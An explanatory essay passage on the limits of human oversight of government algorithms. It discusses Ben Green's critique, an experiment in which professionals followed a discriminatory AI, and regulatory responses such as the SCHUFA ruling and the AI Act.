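In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) objects to relying on human oversight at all, arguing that people can't reliably do what such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight then gives a false sense of security, so agencies adopt flawed algorithms with less scrutiny and can avoid responsibility for the harm they cause. This can happen even when an agency sincerely believes that its staff will catch the errors.

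Green also thinks that oversight doesn't answer the basic objections to a tool. A person who reviews one case at a time can't fix an algorithm that is inaccurate, unfair or based on too narrow a view of the problem. Virginia's judges, however careful, could not have made their weak risk score more accurate.

An experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany supports the claim that oversight is unreliable. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. An overseer who works for the tool's owner may therefore follow advice they recognize as unfair.

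The child welfare staff and the court judge in Dane County seem to have caught errors, which is evidence against a general claim that human oversight fails. But the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied are a reason not to base policy on the assumption that it works everywhere.

Another reply is that removing the person would let every error through. That is true if the agency will use the tool anyway. But Green argues that the promise of oversight may be the reason the agency adopts the tool, so the relevant comparison may be with having no tool. A court already committed to risk scores is better off with a judge who can reject them, but one that had doubts might have been better off not adopting the scores.

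Rules can also avoid the loophole by keeping the designer responsible alongside the judge. After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can't escape its duties just because a bank employee signs the refusal. The AI Act requires human oversight, but it also gives providers duties on data quality, accuracy and documentation. This answers part of Green's objection if regulators enforce those duties and don't accept an overseer as a substitute.

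Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan. The evidence could be expensive, since many counties would struggle to run a trial even as large as Dane County's. A cheaper test would be to give staff old cases with known outcomes, put a wrong score on some of them, and count how many wrong scores and how many correct ones the staff reject.
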